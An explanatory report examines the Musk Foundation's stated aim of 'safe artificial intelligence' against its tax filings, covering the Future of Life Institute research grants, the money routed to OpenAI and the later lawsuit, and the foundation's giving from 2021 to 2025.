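# The Musk Foundation's stated aim of safe artificial intelligence and its record of grants

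## The foundation, its five stated aims and how its grants are recorded

The Musk Foundation is the charity of Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk and his brother Kimbal set it up in December 2001, though many profiles give the year as 2002. Under US law it is a private foundation, a charity usually funded by one donor or family. Private foundations must report every grant to the tax authority and pay out a minimum amount each year. The Musk Foundation held about $16 billion by the end of 2025 (Tronco, *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025*, 2026), which makes it one of the largest private foundations in the world.

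The foundation was tiny for its first fourteen years. The news site Quartz reviewed nearly two decades of its tax filings and found that Musk started it with $2.5 million, that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015, and that it had $57,000 left by 2015. Musk then gave it 1.2 million Tesla shares, worth about $255 million at the time according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and their funders. He gave it about $8 billion more in Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022, according to *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), Internazionale's Italian translation of an article from The Economist. Almost all of the foundation's assets are still stock. At the end of 2024, it listed its shares at a book value of $5.7 million, while their market value was $14.1 billion.

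The Musk Foundation pays no salaries. Its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024 gives its three directors' average weekly hours. Musk, the president, reported one hour. Jared Birchall, who heads Musk's family office (the firm that manages his private wealth), also reported one hour as secretary and treasurer, a post Kimbal Musk used to hold. Matilda Simon, who also works for the family office, reported six minutes. The foundation has no programme staff to write grant guidelines or annual reports, so outsiders must rely mostly on its very short website and its tax returns.

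### The five aims

The foundation's website has one page. Internazionale counts 33 words on it, and the five aims take up 25 of them. Four of them are research and advocacy on renewable energy, the same for human space exploration, medical research on children, and the teaching of science and engineering. The fifth is "development of safe artificial intelligence to benefit humanity", which some writers misquote as ending "for the benefit of humanity".

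The site does not define "safe" or give a budget, a strategy or any way to apply. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, a profile written for fundraisers, notes that the foundation has no mission statement and accepts no unsolicited proposals.

The wording of the AI aim is also loose. Three of the other aims mention research and one mentions education, but only the AI aim mentions development, which means building the technology. Grants to a laboratory that builds AI systems and to researchers who study how such systems go wrong would both fit it.

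The foundation added safe AI to its stated aims late, though the sources do not quite fix the date. On 30 December 2018, *Read All About It! Musk's Philanthropy Deserves Headlines* (2018), from the clean-energy news site CleanTechnica, listed four aims and did not mention AI. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) listed all five when it discussed a Guardian article of 23 January 2019 about the foundation. Taken at face value, these sources suggest that the AI aim was added within a period of about three and a half weeks.

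The narrower window is possible but unproven, because CleanTechnica's writer drew on research by InfluenceWatch and may have copied the list of aims from there without looking at the live site. InfluenceWatch's page has both versions of the list. One paragraph gives four aims and another gives five, and both cite the same visit to the website, on 30 May 2018. The most likely explanation is that the four-aim list dates from that visit and that an editor added the longer one in February 2019, when other footnotes show someone was working on the page. If so, the AI line appeared on the foundation's website at some point between 30 May 2018 and 23 January 2019.

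Looser summaries of the foundation's priorities do not help to narrow down when the AI line first appeared. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk* names only renewable energy, science and engineering education and pediatric health, but it also covers Musk's giving in 2021, after the line had appeared.

Even by the widest range of dates, the line was added more than three years after Musk's $10 million donation for AI safety research, which Galef announced for the recipient, the Future of Life Institute, in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015). Whoever added the line may have been describing past gifts as much as promising new ones.

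### Two legal entities with one name

Two legal entities have filed returns as the Musk Foundation. The older one was a California corporation with the tax number 77-0587507, and its fiscal years ended in June. The present one has the number 85-2133087, reports by calendar year from Austin, Texas, and has been tax-exempt since September 2020. According to its first filing, the *Return of Private Foundation* for 21 July to 31 December 2020, the two merged during 2020, and the new entity survived and took over the old one's assets and some of its tax history.

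A search for AI grants under the current number finds nothing from before July 2020, so it misses all of the foundation's giving in the 2010s, when Musk was funding AI safety research and OpenAI.

Two accurate accounts can also place the same grant in different years, because the older entity's return labelled 2016 runs from July 2016 to June 2017. GrantExec's *Musk Foundation*, an entry in a grants database, lists the older entity's last four grants under 2021. That entity ceased to exist in a merger in 2020, so it must have paid them by then.

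### Form 990-PF and the payout rule

Form 990-PF is the public annual return on which a private foundation reports its finances. For each grant, the foundation lists the recipient's name, address and legal status, and the grant's purpose and amount. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, so the names and amounts are about as reliable as charity data gets. The form comes out well after the year it covers. The foundation signed its 2020 return in November 2021, and reporters obtained its 2025 return in November 2026.

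A grant's purpose entry is much weaker evidence than its amount, because it is free text and the foundation chooses how much to write. The Musk Foundation's list for 2020 has five entries, and none mentions AI. Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online, received $5 million for "education". Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston received $5 million for a Covid-19 vaccine research fund. A science centre on Long Island received $100,000 for "science and technology", and the food-bank network Feeding Texas received $100,000 for "public charity support". The longest entry runs to several lines and explains why Sacred Heart University returned $50,000. A phrase like "public charity support" would fit almost any charitable grant and doesn't show what work the money paid for.

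The same return shows how the payout rule works. The calculation starts with the average value of a foundation's investments over the year and includes some deductions, although the rule is often summed up as "5% of assets".

| Step in the 2020 calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average value of investments and cash | $416,752,262 |
| Less 1.5%, treated as working cash | $6,251,284 |
| Base for the rule | $410,500,978 |
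| 5% of the base | $20,525,049 |
| Less tax on investment income | $2,166,517 |
| Amount the foundation had to distribute | $18,358,532 |
| Grants and charitable expenses in the period | $10,237,958 |
| Credit from the older entity's past giving | $8,120,574 |

The last two rows add up to exactly the amount due. The foundation gave a little over half of it in new money and covered the rest with credit inherited in the merger. A foundation that distributes more than it must can carry the excess forward for five years, according to *Taxes on failure to distribute income* by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The averaging also made a large difference, because the foundation's assets had reached $2.96 billion by 31 December 2020, about seven times the average in the first row.

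A foundation that distributes less than required in one year has until the end of the next to make up the difference. The IRS's *Taxes on private foundation failure to distribute income* describes a 30% tax on whatever remains undistributed after that, so money due for 2024 had to go out by the end of 2025. If the foundation still does not distribute the money after a notice from the IRS, a further 100% tax applies. A single year's total therefore cannot show whether a foundation broke the rule.

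The rule also doesn't depend on which causes a foundation funds, so the Musk Foundation could meet it every year without spending anything on AI, or miss it in a year when most of the money went to AI safety.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, such as Fidelity Charitable or Vanguard Charitable. According to the IRS, the sponsor has legal control over the money once it is in the account, though the donor can still advise where it should go. In practice, the sponsor makes grants that the donor recommends.

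Suppose a foundation sends $5 million to a sponsor in March and gives the purpose as "public charity support". Its return for that year lists the sponsor and the $5 million. Eighteen months later, the donor recommends a $1 million grant to a university group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The sponsor makes the grant and reports it among thousands of others, without naming the account it came from. The university never appears on the foundation's list of grants. The other $4 million could stay in the account for decades without changing that list.

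The Musk Foundation has used donor-advised funds on a large scale. The older entity's return for 2016 lists a grant of $37.8 million to Vanguard Charitable, which was more than three-quarters of the $47.8 million it gave that year and, as Nonprofit Quarterly pointed out, its largest grant up to then. The present entity answered "No" on its return for 2020 to a question about payments to donor-advised funds that it or its insiders could advise, and "Yes" on its return for 2024.

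The law professor Ray Madoff, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, objects that these transfers to donor-advised funds undermine the payout rule. Congress wrote the rule in 1969 so that donated money would reach the public in reasonable time. A foundation cannot satisfy it by paying another private foundation, which might hold the money. A donor-advised fund can hold the money just as long, but its sponsor counts as a public charity, so the transfer counts towards the 5%. Madoff wants Congress to end that treatment. The transfers are legal, however, and the donor cannot take back the money, which can go only to charity. Quartz, which calls the funds "black boxes", also found the practice ordinary among Silicon Valley founders.

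For the AI question, the objection about timing is secondary. A transfer to a sponsor is not evidence for or against the funding of AI safety, since some or none of that $37.8 million may have reached AI safety researchers.

### What counts as a match

The recipient named in the foundation's filings is not always the organisation that did the work, so matching a grant to the aim of safe artificial intelligence can mean tracing the money past the first recipient. For example, Quartz found $10 million in the filings for YC.org, a research group that the start-up investor Y Combinator had set up to make grants to other charities.

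The next thing to check is the grant's stated purpose. A mention of AI there is enough to classify the grant as AI-related, but if the purpose is vague, the classification depends on the recipient's work.

AI's share of all the foundation's giving is measured here in dollars, because grant sizes are so uneven that counting grants would mislead. Quartz put the foundation's median grant at $10,000, a thousandth of one $10 million AI grant, while YC.org and two donor-advised funds together received 86% of everything it had reported giving up to then.

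The biggest source of confusion is who paid. News reports tend not to distinguish between money from Musk, his foundation and his companies. For example, Galef wrote that Musk had decided to donate $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, while Inside Philanthropy credits the foundation. A personal gift may reveal a lot about Musk's priorities, but it is not part of the foundation's record. Neither is a grant by a donor-advised fund, or anything spent by xAI, the AI company that Musk founded and SpaceX bought in February 2026.

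The website's wording covers both building AI and making it safe, so this report separates two kinds of grant. An AI safety grant is one whose recipient or stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI, or to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. An AI development grant goes to an organisation that builds AI systems, whatever its safety aims. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and which Musk co-founded as a nonprofit laboratory, builds AI systems, so money for it counts as AI development even though its founders spoke of safety from the start. Readers who find this too strict can add the two kinds together, but a combined figure would not show how much went to safety work alone.

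## Grants to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its work closely fits the Musk Foundation's AI aim, and two large gifts link it to Musk. The first, $10 million in 2015, funded an open competition in AI safety research, but the evidence suggests that the foundation was not the donor. The second, $4 million in 2021, is listed in the foundation's tax return.

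### The 2015 research competition

The first gift followed a three-day conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part and Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, paid for the whole event. The conference led to a document on research priorities and an open letter that more than 8,600 people signed. Musk then announced the donation. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in FLI's announcement, which appeared in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He added that he agreed with them.

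FLI soon called for proposals for a first round of grants, worth about $6 million of the $10 million. Project grants were for individuals and small teams, and centre grants were for new institutions that would work on policy and forecasting. CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk and had Musk as an adviser, expected most of the money to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

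About 300 researchers applied for a total of $105 million. Reviewers chose finalists from the first-round proposals, a panel met in late June to decide the awards, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the awards totaled roughly 7% of the money requested.

The reviewers had found more good proposals than $6 million would cover. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had followed the competition from the start and added $1,186,000. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for moving 11 proposals into the second round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before it added its money.

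The extra money also made it easier for FLI to meet a condition on Musk's gift, which was that the $6 million be paid out evenly over three years. One-year projects could use only the first year's $2 million, so if FLI funded many of them, it would have money left in the later years and nothing to spend it on. Open Philanthropy's staff helped rework some projects' budgets to run for longer, and its grant made room for shorter projects.

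FLI put the total awarded at $7.1 million. The 37 amounts in its annual report add up to slightly less, $6.7 million, and the report doesn't explain the gap. Sorted by project title, they divide like this:

| Type of grant | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research projects | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% |
| Policy, ethics, strategy and forecasting projects | 7 | $724,190 | 11% |
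| Oxford–Cambridge research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

The split is approximate because the research centre planned both technical and policy work, and the technical row includes a study of the threats AI poses to the financial system. But under any reasonable classification, technical research got the majority that CSER expected.

The first round used $6 million of Musk's $10 million donation, and the other $4 million was for later in the programme. Some reports do not make this division clear. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, for example, describes the $10 million donation as funding the 37 projects.

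### What the winners worked on and produced

The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, for a project on "value alignment", which means giving AI systems goals that match what people want. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for related work. A programmer usually specifies an AI system's goal, and a badly specified goal can lead to harm even if the system pursues it perfectly. Researchers on value learning try to have the system infer people's preferences from their behaviour instead. But people often act against their own values, out of haste or ignorance, so a system that assumes their behaviour always reflects their values will misjudge what they value. The title of Evans's project, *Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is"*, refers to this problem.

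Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. The biggest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for the research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts the award at £1 million and reports that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER would share it.

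Much less evidence is available about results. The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half into the projects. It gives FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant winners had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, so as not to damage anyone's reputation, but it did
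name a workshop run by Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, at a major machine learning conference in 2016. It thought the workshop had helped the field to grow.

Open Philanthropy had mixed views of the projects. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. It would probably not have funded the six projects it classed as policy and strategy work. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. Of the eight projects that had fallen below the cut-off, six had gone fairly well after a year and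 two had made less progress than expected.

Open Philanthropy also worried more broadly that some researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to win money and then carry on as before. Small budgets may have made this worse. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and many three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, was under-represented among the winners.

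Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the competition, and FLI's staff reviewed its write-up before publication, which makes its praise somewhat less convincing and its criticisms more so. It valued the competition mainly for drawing academics into a new field and making the subject respectable, effects that are harder to measure than papers. It thought the publicity might have been connected to a later US military research programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence of a link.

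### Who paid the $10 million

Inside Philanthropy says the Musk Foundation gave the $10 million in 2015, but the foundation could not have paid that much that year. It gave away only about $6.9 million in total from 2002 to 2015, by Quartz's figures, and Musk did not give it his large block of Tesla shares until 2016.

The foundation's filings leave little room for later payments to FLI in instalments. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the return for July 2016 to June 2017 lists only two grants. One was $37.8 million to Vanguard Charitable, and the other $10 million matches the grant to YC.org, which the next section covers. YC.org and two donor-advised funds received $60 million, or 86% of the foundation's giving. That leaves just under $10 million for about 200 other recipients, which is too little to include a direct $10 million grant to FLI. A smaller instalment would fit, but no source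 reports one.

FLI's documents, Galef's notice of the gift and Fortune (2015) all name Musk as the donor. In its annual report, FLI also thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing "the donor advised fund that has enabled our grantmaking". FLI's list of winners gives the amount "recommended" for each, which is the usual wording for these funds. The report doesn't identify whose money was in the fund.

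FLI's tax returns are consistent with this arrangement. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows contributions from all donors of $2.1 million in 2015, $3.3 million in 2016, $2.3 million in 2017 and $2.7 million in 2018. None of these totals could include a $10 million lump sum, but each is large enough to include a $2 million instalment. FLI's annual report gives its 2015 spending as $2.9 million, while its tax return shows expenses of $1.7 million. One possible reason is that the sponsor paid some of the winners directly, so the money never entered FLI's accounts.

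Musk most likely gave the money personally, and at least some of it probably went through the account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation's account at Vanguard Charitable did not exist until 2016, so it cannot have paid the first grants, but it could have paid later instalments without leaving a public trace. None of these documents identifies the original payer, so personal payment remains an inference. Still, on this evidence the $10 million does not belong in the foundation's record, although it is the gift that best fits the foundation's stated aim.

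### The foundation's $4 million grant in 2021

The foundation supported FLI directly six years later. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, found a $4 million grant to the institute in the foundation's tax return for 2021. Intellispect, a website that compiles nonprofit tax data, lists the grant's full purpose as "support research and initiatives for safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". The grant was 2.5% of the $159.9 million the foundation gave that year.

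The grant's purpose entry doesn't mention AI, so the grant has to be classified by FLI's work. AI was FLI's main subject from its first year, which is enough to count this as an AI safety grant. But FLI also worked on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and could have spent some of the money on those, so the $4 million is an upper limit on what the grant contributed to AI safety.

The foundation did not explain why it chose FLI. The simplest explanation is that Musk was one of the institute's advisers. Alexander reports that several grant recipients named Igor Kurganov as their main contact at the foundation. Kurganov is a professional poker player turned philanthropist who is active in effective altruism, and AI risk is one of that movement's priorities. However, no source connects him to this grant, and Alexander saw few obvious signs of the movement's influence on Musk's giving.

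FLI received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, and the Musk Foundation's grant made up about 0.6% of that. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch. Without his gift, the total would have been about $4.7 million, and the foundation's share about 85%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page credits Musk with seed money for the 2015 programme and Buterin with the 2021 gift, but it omits the Musk Foundation's $4 million. A reader relying on the page would conclude that Musk's support ended with the research competition.

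### The 2023 pause letter and later support

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was FLI's main funder, citing the institute's entry in the EU transparency register, where organisations that lobby EU bodies declare their finances. Critics suspected that Musk, who started xAI that year, wanted to slow his competitors.

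FLI's accounts support only a narrow version of the funding claim. The Musk Foundation was the main funder in 2021 only if Buterin's gift is left out, and was otherwise a very minor one. In 2022, the last full year before the letter, FLI received only $21,898 from all its donors, so new money from Musk was not keeping the institute going when it wrote the letter.

That doesn't settle whether Musk had influence, since he was also an adviser and could have shared his views without donating. FLI says publicly that he had none. In an earlier version of its *Finances* page, with figures for 2024, FLI says that its five-member board and internal teams determine its policy positions, and that no donor influences them except Tallinn, who sits on the board. The current version repeats the denial for all other donors "past or present". Outsiders have no direct way to check these claims. The financial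 evidence is firmer. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025 and drew on its endowment for whatever its income did not cover.

FLI also refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The current page names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, but the earlier version did not. As worded, the rule covers companies, so it would not stop the Musk Foundation, a charity, from giving again.

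No source records another gift from the foundation to FLI after 2021. FLI's total for 2022 rules out a substantial gift that year. For 2024, FLI reported $85,000 from individual and new donors. Its tax return for that year shows $21.1 million in contributions, but much of that may be money from the endowment, which FLI used to cover most of its costs. FLI's records are least clear for 2023, when its financial statement shows $4.9 million in donations without naming the donors, so the foundation's own list of grants is better evidence for that year.

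## Grants to OpenAI

The Musk Foundation's older filings contain one large grant for AI, $10 million that the foundation paid to OpenAI through another charity. This was more than twice the size of the 2021 grant to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI also received nearly three times as much as the $10 million through donor-advised funds, and much of that probably originally came from the foundation too.

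### What OpenAI was for in 2015

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with the engineer Greg Brockman, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator. Musk and Altman were its co-chairs. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quotes in a court motion, states that its purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also states that the technology will benefit the public and that OpenAI will try to make it open source, meaning free for anyone to use and modify.

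The purpose clause is worded much like the Musk Foundation's AI aim but does not mention safety. The founders did discuss safety in their emails, agreeing that it "should be a first-class requirement", according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. They also agreed that someone other than Google should build artificial general intelligence, so they meant from the start to build the technology as well as study its risks.

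Altman asked Musk in 2015 for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million in all. OpenAI says Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless and wanted to announce $1 billion. The launch announcement said donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI's tax filings show $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020.

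### The $10 million grant

The Musk Foundation gave $10 million to YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor because OpenAI did not yet have its own tax-exempt status. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a project and passes them on. According to Brown's *OpenAI*, an article for the news site Inverse that retells the Guardian's reporting, YC.org passed the $10 million to OpenAI later in 2016.

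The grant is almost certainly the smaller of the two that Nonprofit Quarterly counted in the return for July 2016 to June 2017. Neither Nonprofit Quarterly nor Quartz quotes the purpose that the foundation recorded for it. Quartz describes only YC.org's general aim, which would not lead a reader to connect the grant with AI.

By Quartz's figures, the grant was about half of all the money the foundation had donated by then, excluding its gifts to donor-advised funds.

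OpenAI later argued in court that money sent through YC.org was never a donation to OpenAI, because a fiscal sponsor must keep control of the money it receives. That may be correct under tax law, but it is weak evidence of where the foundation meant the money to go. YC.org had assured Musk beforehand that it would be able to grant the funds to OpenAI, and it later granted them.

### The money that went through donor-advised funds

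Once OpenAI had tax-exempt status, Musk's side switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The January 2026 ruling on FindLaw puts everything OpenAI received from him, including the money from YC.org, at about $38 million. It came in two streams:

- $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017
- $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020

Five quarterly payments and the rent total $37.7 million. The last quarterly payment was in May 2017, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, trial coverage on AIChief. Just under $10 million of the rent was paid after Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. If YC.org handled only the foundation's $10 million, the donor-advised funds supplied the other $28 million.

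The $38 million that OpenAI received is only coincidentally close to the foundation's transfer to Vanguard, which InfluenceWatch gives as $37,798,322. OpenAI's total includes the YC.org money and some from Fidelity, so at least $10 million of the Vanguard transfer must have gone elsewhere or stayed in the account.

The foundation sent the two sponsors enough to cover the gifts. Impala, a grants database, lists $20.7 million from the older entity to Fidelity, as well as the $37.8 million to Vanguard. The total of $58.5 million is about twice what OpenAI received through them. The remaining $30 million or more could have gone to any charity, including one that works on AI safety.

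It is harder to establish whether the foundation's transfers were the source of OpenAI's $28 million. The ruling treats Musk as the donor throughout. OpenAI's motion says that he received tax benefits when he gave to the funds, which sounds like personal giving. But the motion says the same about his donations to YC.org, and the foundation's return appears to record that payment, so the lawyers evidently did not separate Musk's money from his foundation's. The motion's discussion of the donor-advised funds also includes a footnote on the payout rule that names the Musk Foundation, which suggests that the foundation had paid into the funds.

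So the foundation was probably the source of most or all of the $28 million. But its only traceable grant for OpenAI was the $10 million, and the sponsors were legally the donors of the rest.

### The competing totals

The amount Musk says he gave OpenAI has fallen over time. In March 2023 he wrote that he had donated about $100 million, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog later reported that he put the figure at around $50 million. By early 2025 he was suing over a donation of $44 million, according to *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him at the trial in April 2026 on how much he had contributed. Musk answered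 that he had also given his reputation and the company's name. The judge told him to answer the question, and he said $38 million.

| Total | Who gave the figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 million | Musk, March 2023 | Mollman |
| About $50 million | Musk, later in 2023 | ForkLog |
| $44 million | Musk's legal claim | *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* |
| Less than $45 million | OpenAI, in reply to Musk's first lawsuit | OpenAI |
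| $38 million | Musk, under oath in 2026 | AIChief |
| About $38 million | The court, from payment records | FindLaw |
| $10 million | The foundation's filings, for YC.org | Quartz |

The best figure is $38 million, because neither side disputed it in court and it matches the schedule of payments. It is also consistent with OpenAI's less precise figure of "less than $45 million". Nobody has explained the extra $6 million in Musk's earlier claim. Musk also gave OpenAI four Tesla cars, which went to employees as bonuses, but they could account for only a small part of the difference.

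On these numbers, Musk's side supplied about 29% of the contributions OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. The amount was more than Altman had asked for in 2015 but less than 4% of the $1 billion in the launch announcement. The foundation's traceable grant made up 7.5% of the total contributions.

### What the court decided about the gifts

Musk sued in 2024, claiming among other things that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by turning itself into a business. A charitable trust exists when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose that the recipient must respect. In the standard legal example, a gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes.

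Conditions on the gifts were therefore central to the case, but there was little evidence about them. According to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, no contract or gift agreement recorded any restrictions, and the judge called the question a "toss-up" in March 2025. But Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to block OpenAI's planned restructuring if the donations had created a trust.

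OpenAI argued that its tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted gifts and that Musk, who had access to them, never objected. Musk testified that he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. His lawyer also relied on his reply to Altman's 2015 request for money, in which Musk called governance "critical". The judge found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to trial.

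The judge decided at that stage whether Musk had lost the right to sue by giving through intermediaries. OpenAI argued that he had, because the sponsors owned the money once they received it, so the donors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org rather than Musk. It relied on an earlier case, *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor complained that a sponsor's fees were too high and lost because he had kept no rights over the fees.

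The judge thought the comparison failed because Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money, and his claim rested on the right to recommend where the money goes, which donors to these funds keep. He had recommended OpenAI, and the sponsors had paid. She added that the opposite rule would make a great many charitable gifts unenforceable. Neither side could name an occasion when a sponsor or YC.org had failed to pass on Musk's money as directed, so in practice he decided where it went, whatever the legal position.

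The trial did not settle the question of conditions. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the trust claim as untimely, without ruling on its merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult. It is unclear whether Musk appealed.

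The ruling on donor-advised funds is therefore one trial judge's view, which other courts can reject. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* says the larger questions about donors' wishes remain unanswered. It notes that such cases usually depend on a written gift agreement, and that even with one, a donor may have no right to sue.

### Whether it was money for safe AI

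In 2016 there was a reasonable case that funding OpenAI served the foundation's aim of safe artificial intelligence. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose founders had included safety in their plans, and its researchers soon published work on the subject. In June 2016 one of them, John Schulman, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with researchers from Google, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper described practical ways a learning system can go wrong, such as finding a loophole in its goal or causing damage as a side effect.

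A year later OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways that the model predicted people would prefer. The method was a practical approach to the problem that Russell and Evans were studying with money from the 2015 research competition. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, so the research improved both safety and a commercial product.

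OpenAI's stated purpose was to develop and distribute AI. It was never mainly a safety organisation, and donors could see that in 2016. Its accounts listed no restricted gifts, so it was free to spend the foundation's money on any of its research. The terms Musk later said he had attached concerned ownership and openness. He may have seen both as ways to stop a single company from controlling the technology, but neither would have required OpenAI to spend money on safety research.

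Musk's position also makes the grant look less like ordinary philanthropy, because he was president of the foundation that paid and co-chair of the organisation that benefited. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* alleges that in early 2017 Musk had OpenAI staff help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla. OpenAI published this account while fighting him in court, so it had reason to choose unflattering episodes. If the account is accurate, researchers at a charity his foundation supported spent significant time on his company's product.

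Later events weaken the case further, mostly for the later money. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a profit-making arm with a cap on investors' returns. It moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit. Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion. The rent payments continued for another year and a half after the announcement, until 14 September 2020. Musk knew about the new arm, because he asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in it. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk how much the nonprofit had handed over.

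OpenAI's nonprofit later funded safety work elsewhere. Its 2024 tax return lists $7.6 million in grants under a programme that included research on AI safety and alignment as well as economic projects. Those grants came eight years after the foundation's and are little evidence of how OpenAI used the earlier money.

The 2016 payment still counts as a grant for AI development, made to a developer that took safety seriously. OpenAI had not yet announced its profit-making arm when the line about AI appeared on the foundation's website, so whoever wrote the line could still have described the grant that way in good faith.

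## What the filings for 2021 to 2025 show

The Musk Foundation's giving grew about tenfold, from $47.8 million in the year of its grant for OpenAI to $474.3 million in 2024. The only AI safety organisation among the known recipients in the latest five years of returns is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which received $4 million in 2021.

The figures below come from the databases Intellispect (for 2021) and GrantExec (for 2022), the Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF* filings for 2023 and 2024, and Tronco's report on the 2025 return.

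| Year | Total | Largest recipients | To donor-advised funds | AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $159.9 million | St. Jude children's hospital, $55.0 million; XPRIZE, $54.0 million | None among the six grants Intellispect lists | FLI, $4.0 million |
| 2022 | $160.5 million | The Foundation, $99.9 million; Khan Academy, $7.0 million | Fidelity Charitable, $36.1 million | None among the 20 largest grants |
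| 2023 | $236.6 million | The Foundation, $137.1 million; XPRIZE, $54.0 million | Fidelity Charitable, $25.0 million | None |
| 2024 | $474.3 million | The Foundation, $370.0 million; Baylor Scott & White Healthcare, $7.2 million | Fidelity Charitable, $35.0 million | None |
| 2025 | Nearly $400 million | The Foundation, over $310 million; Regional One Health Foundation, $9.4 million | Fidelity Charitable, $20 million | None among the recipients Tronco names |

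The evidence is firmest for 2023 and 2024. The returns for those years list 98 grants in total, and no purpose entry mentions AI. GrantExec names the 20 largest of the 31 grants for 2022, which it labels 2023. The other 11 add up to about $0.4 million, so any AI safety grant that year must have been very small.

The totals for 2021 and 2025 are less certain. Intellispect lists six of the 42 grants for 2021, and the other 36 total $27.0 million, so the $4 million to FLI is a minimum for AI safety that year. The recipients Tronco names for 2025 received about $345 million. The remaining $50 million or so could include several AI safety grants larger than the one to FLI.

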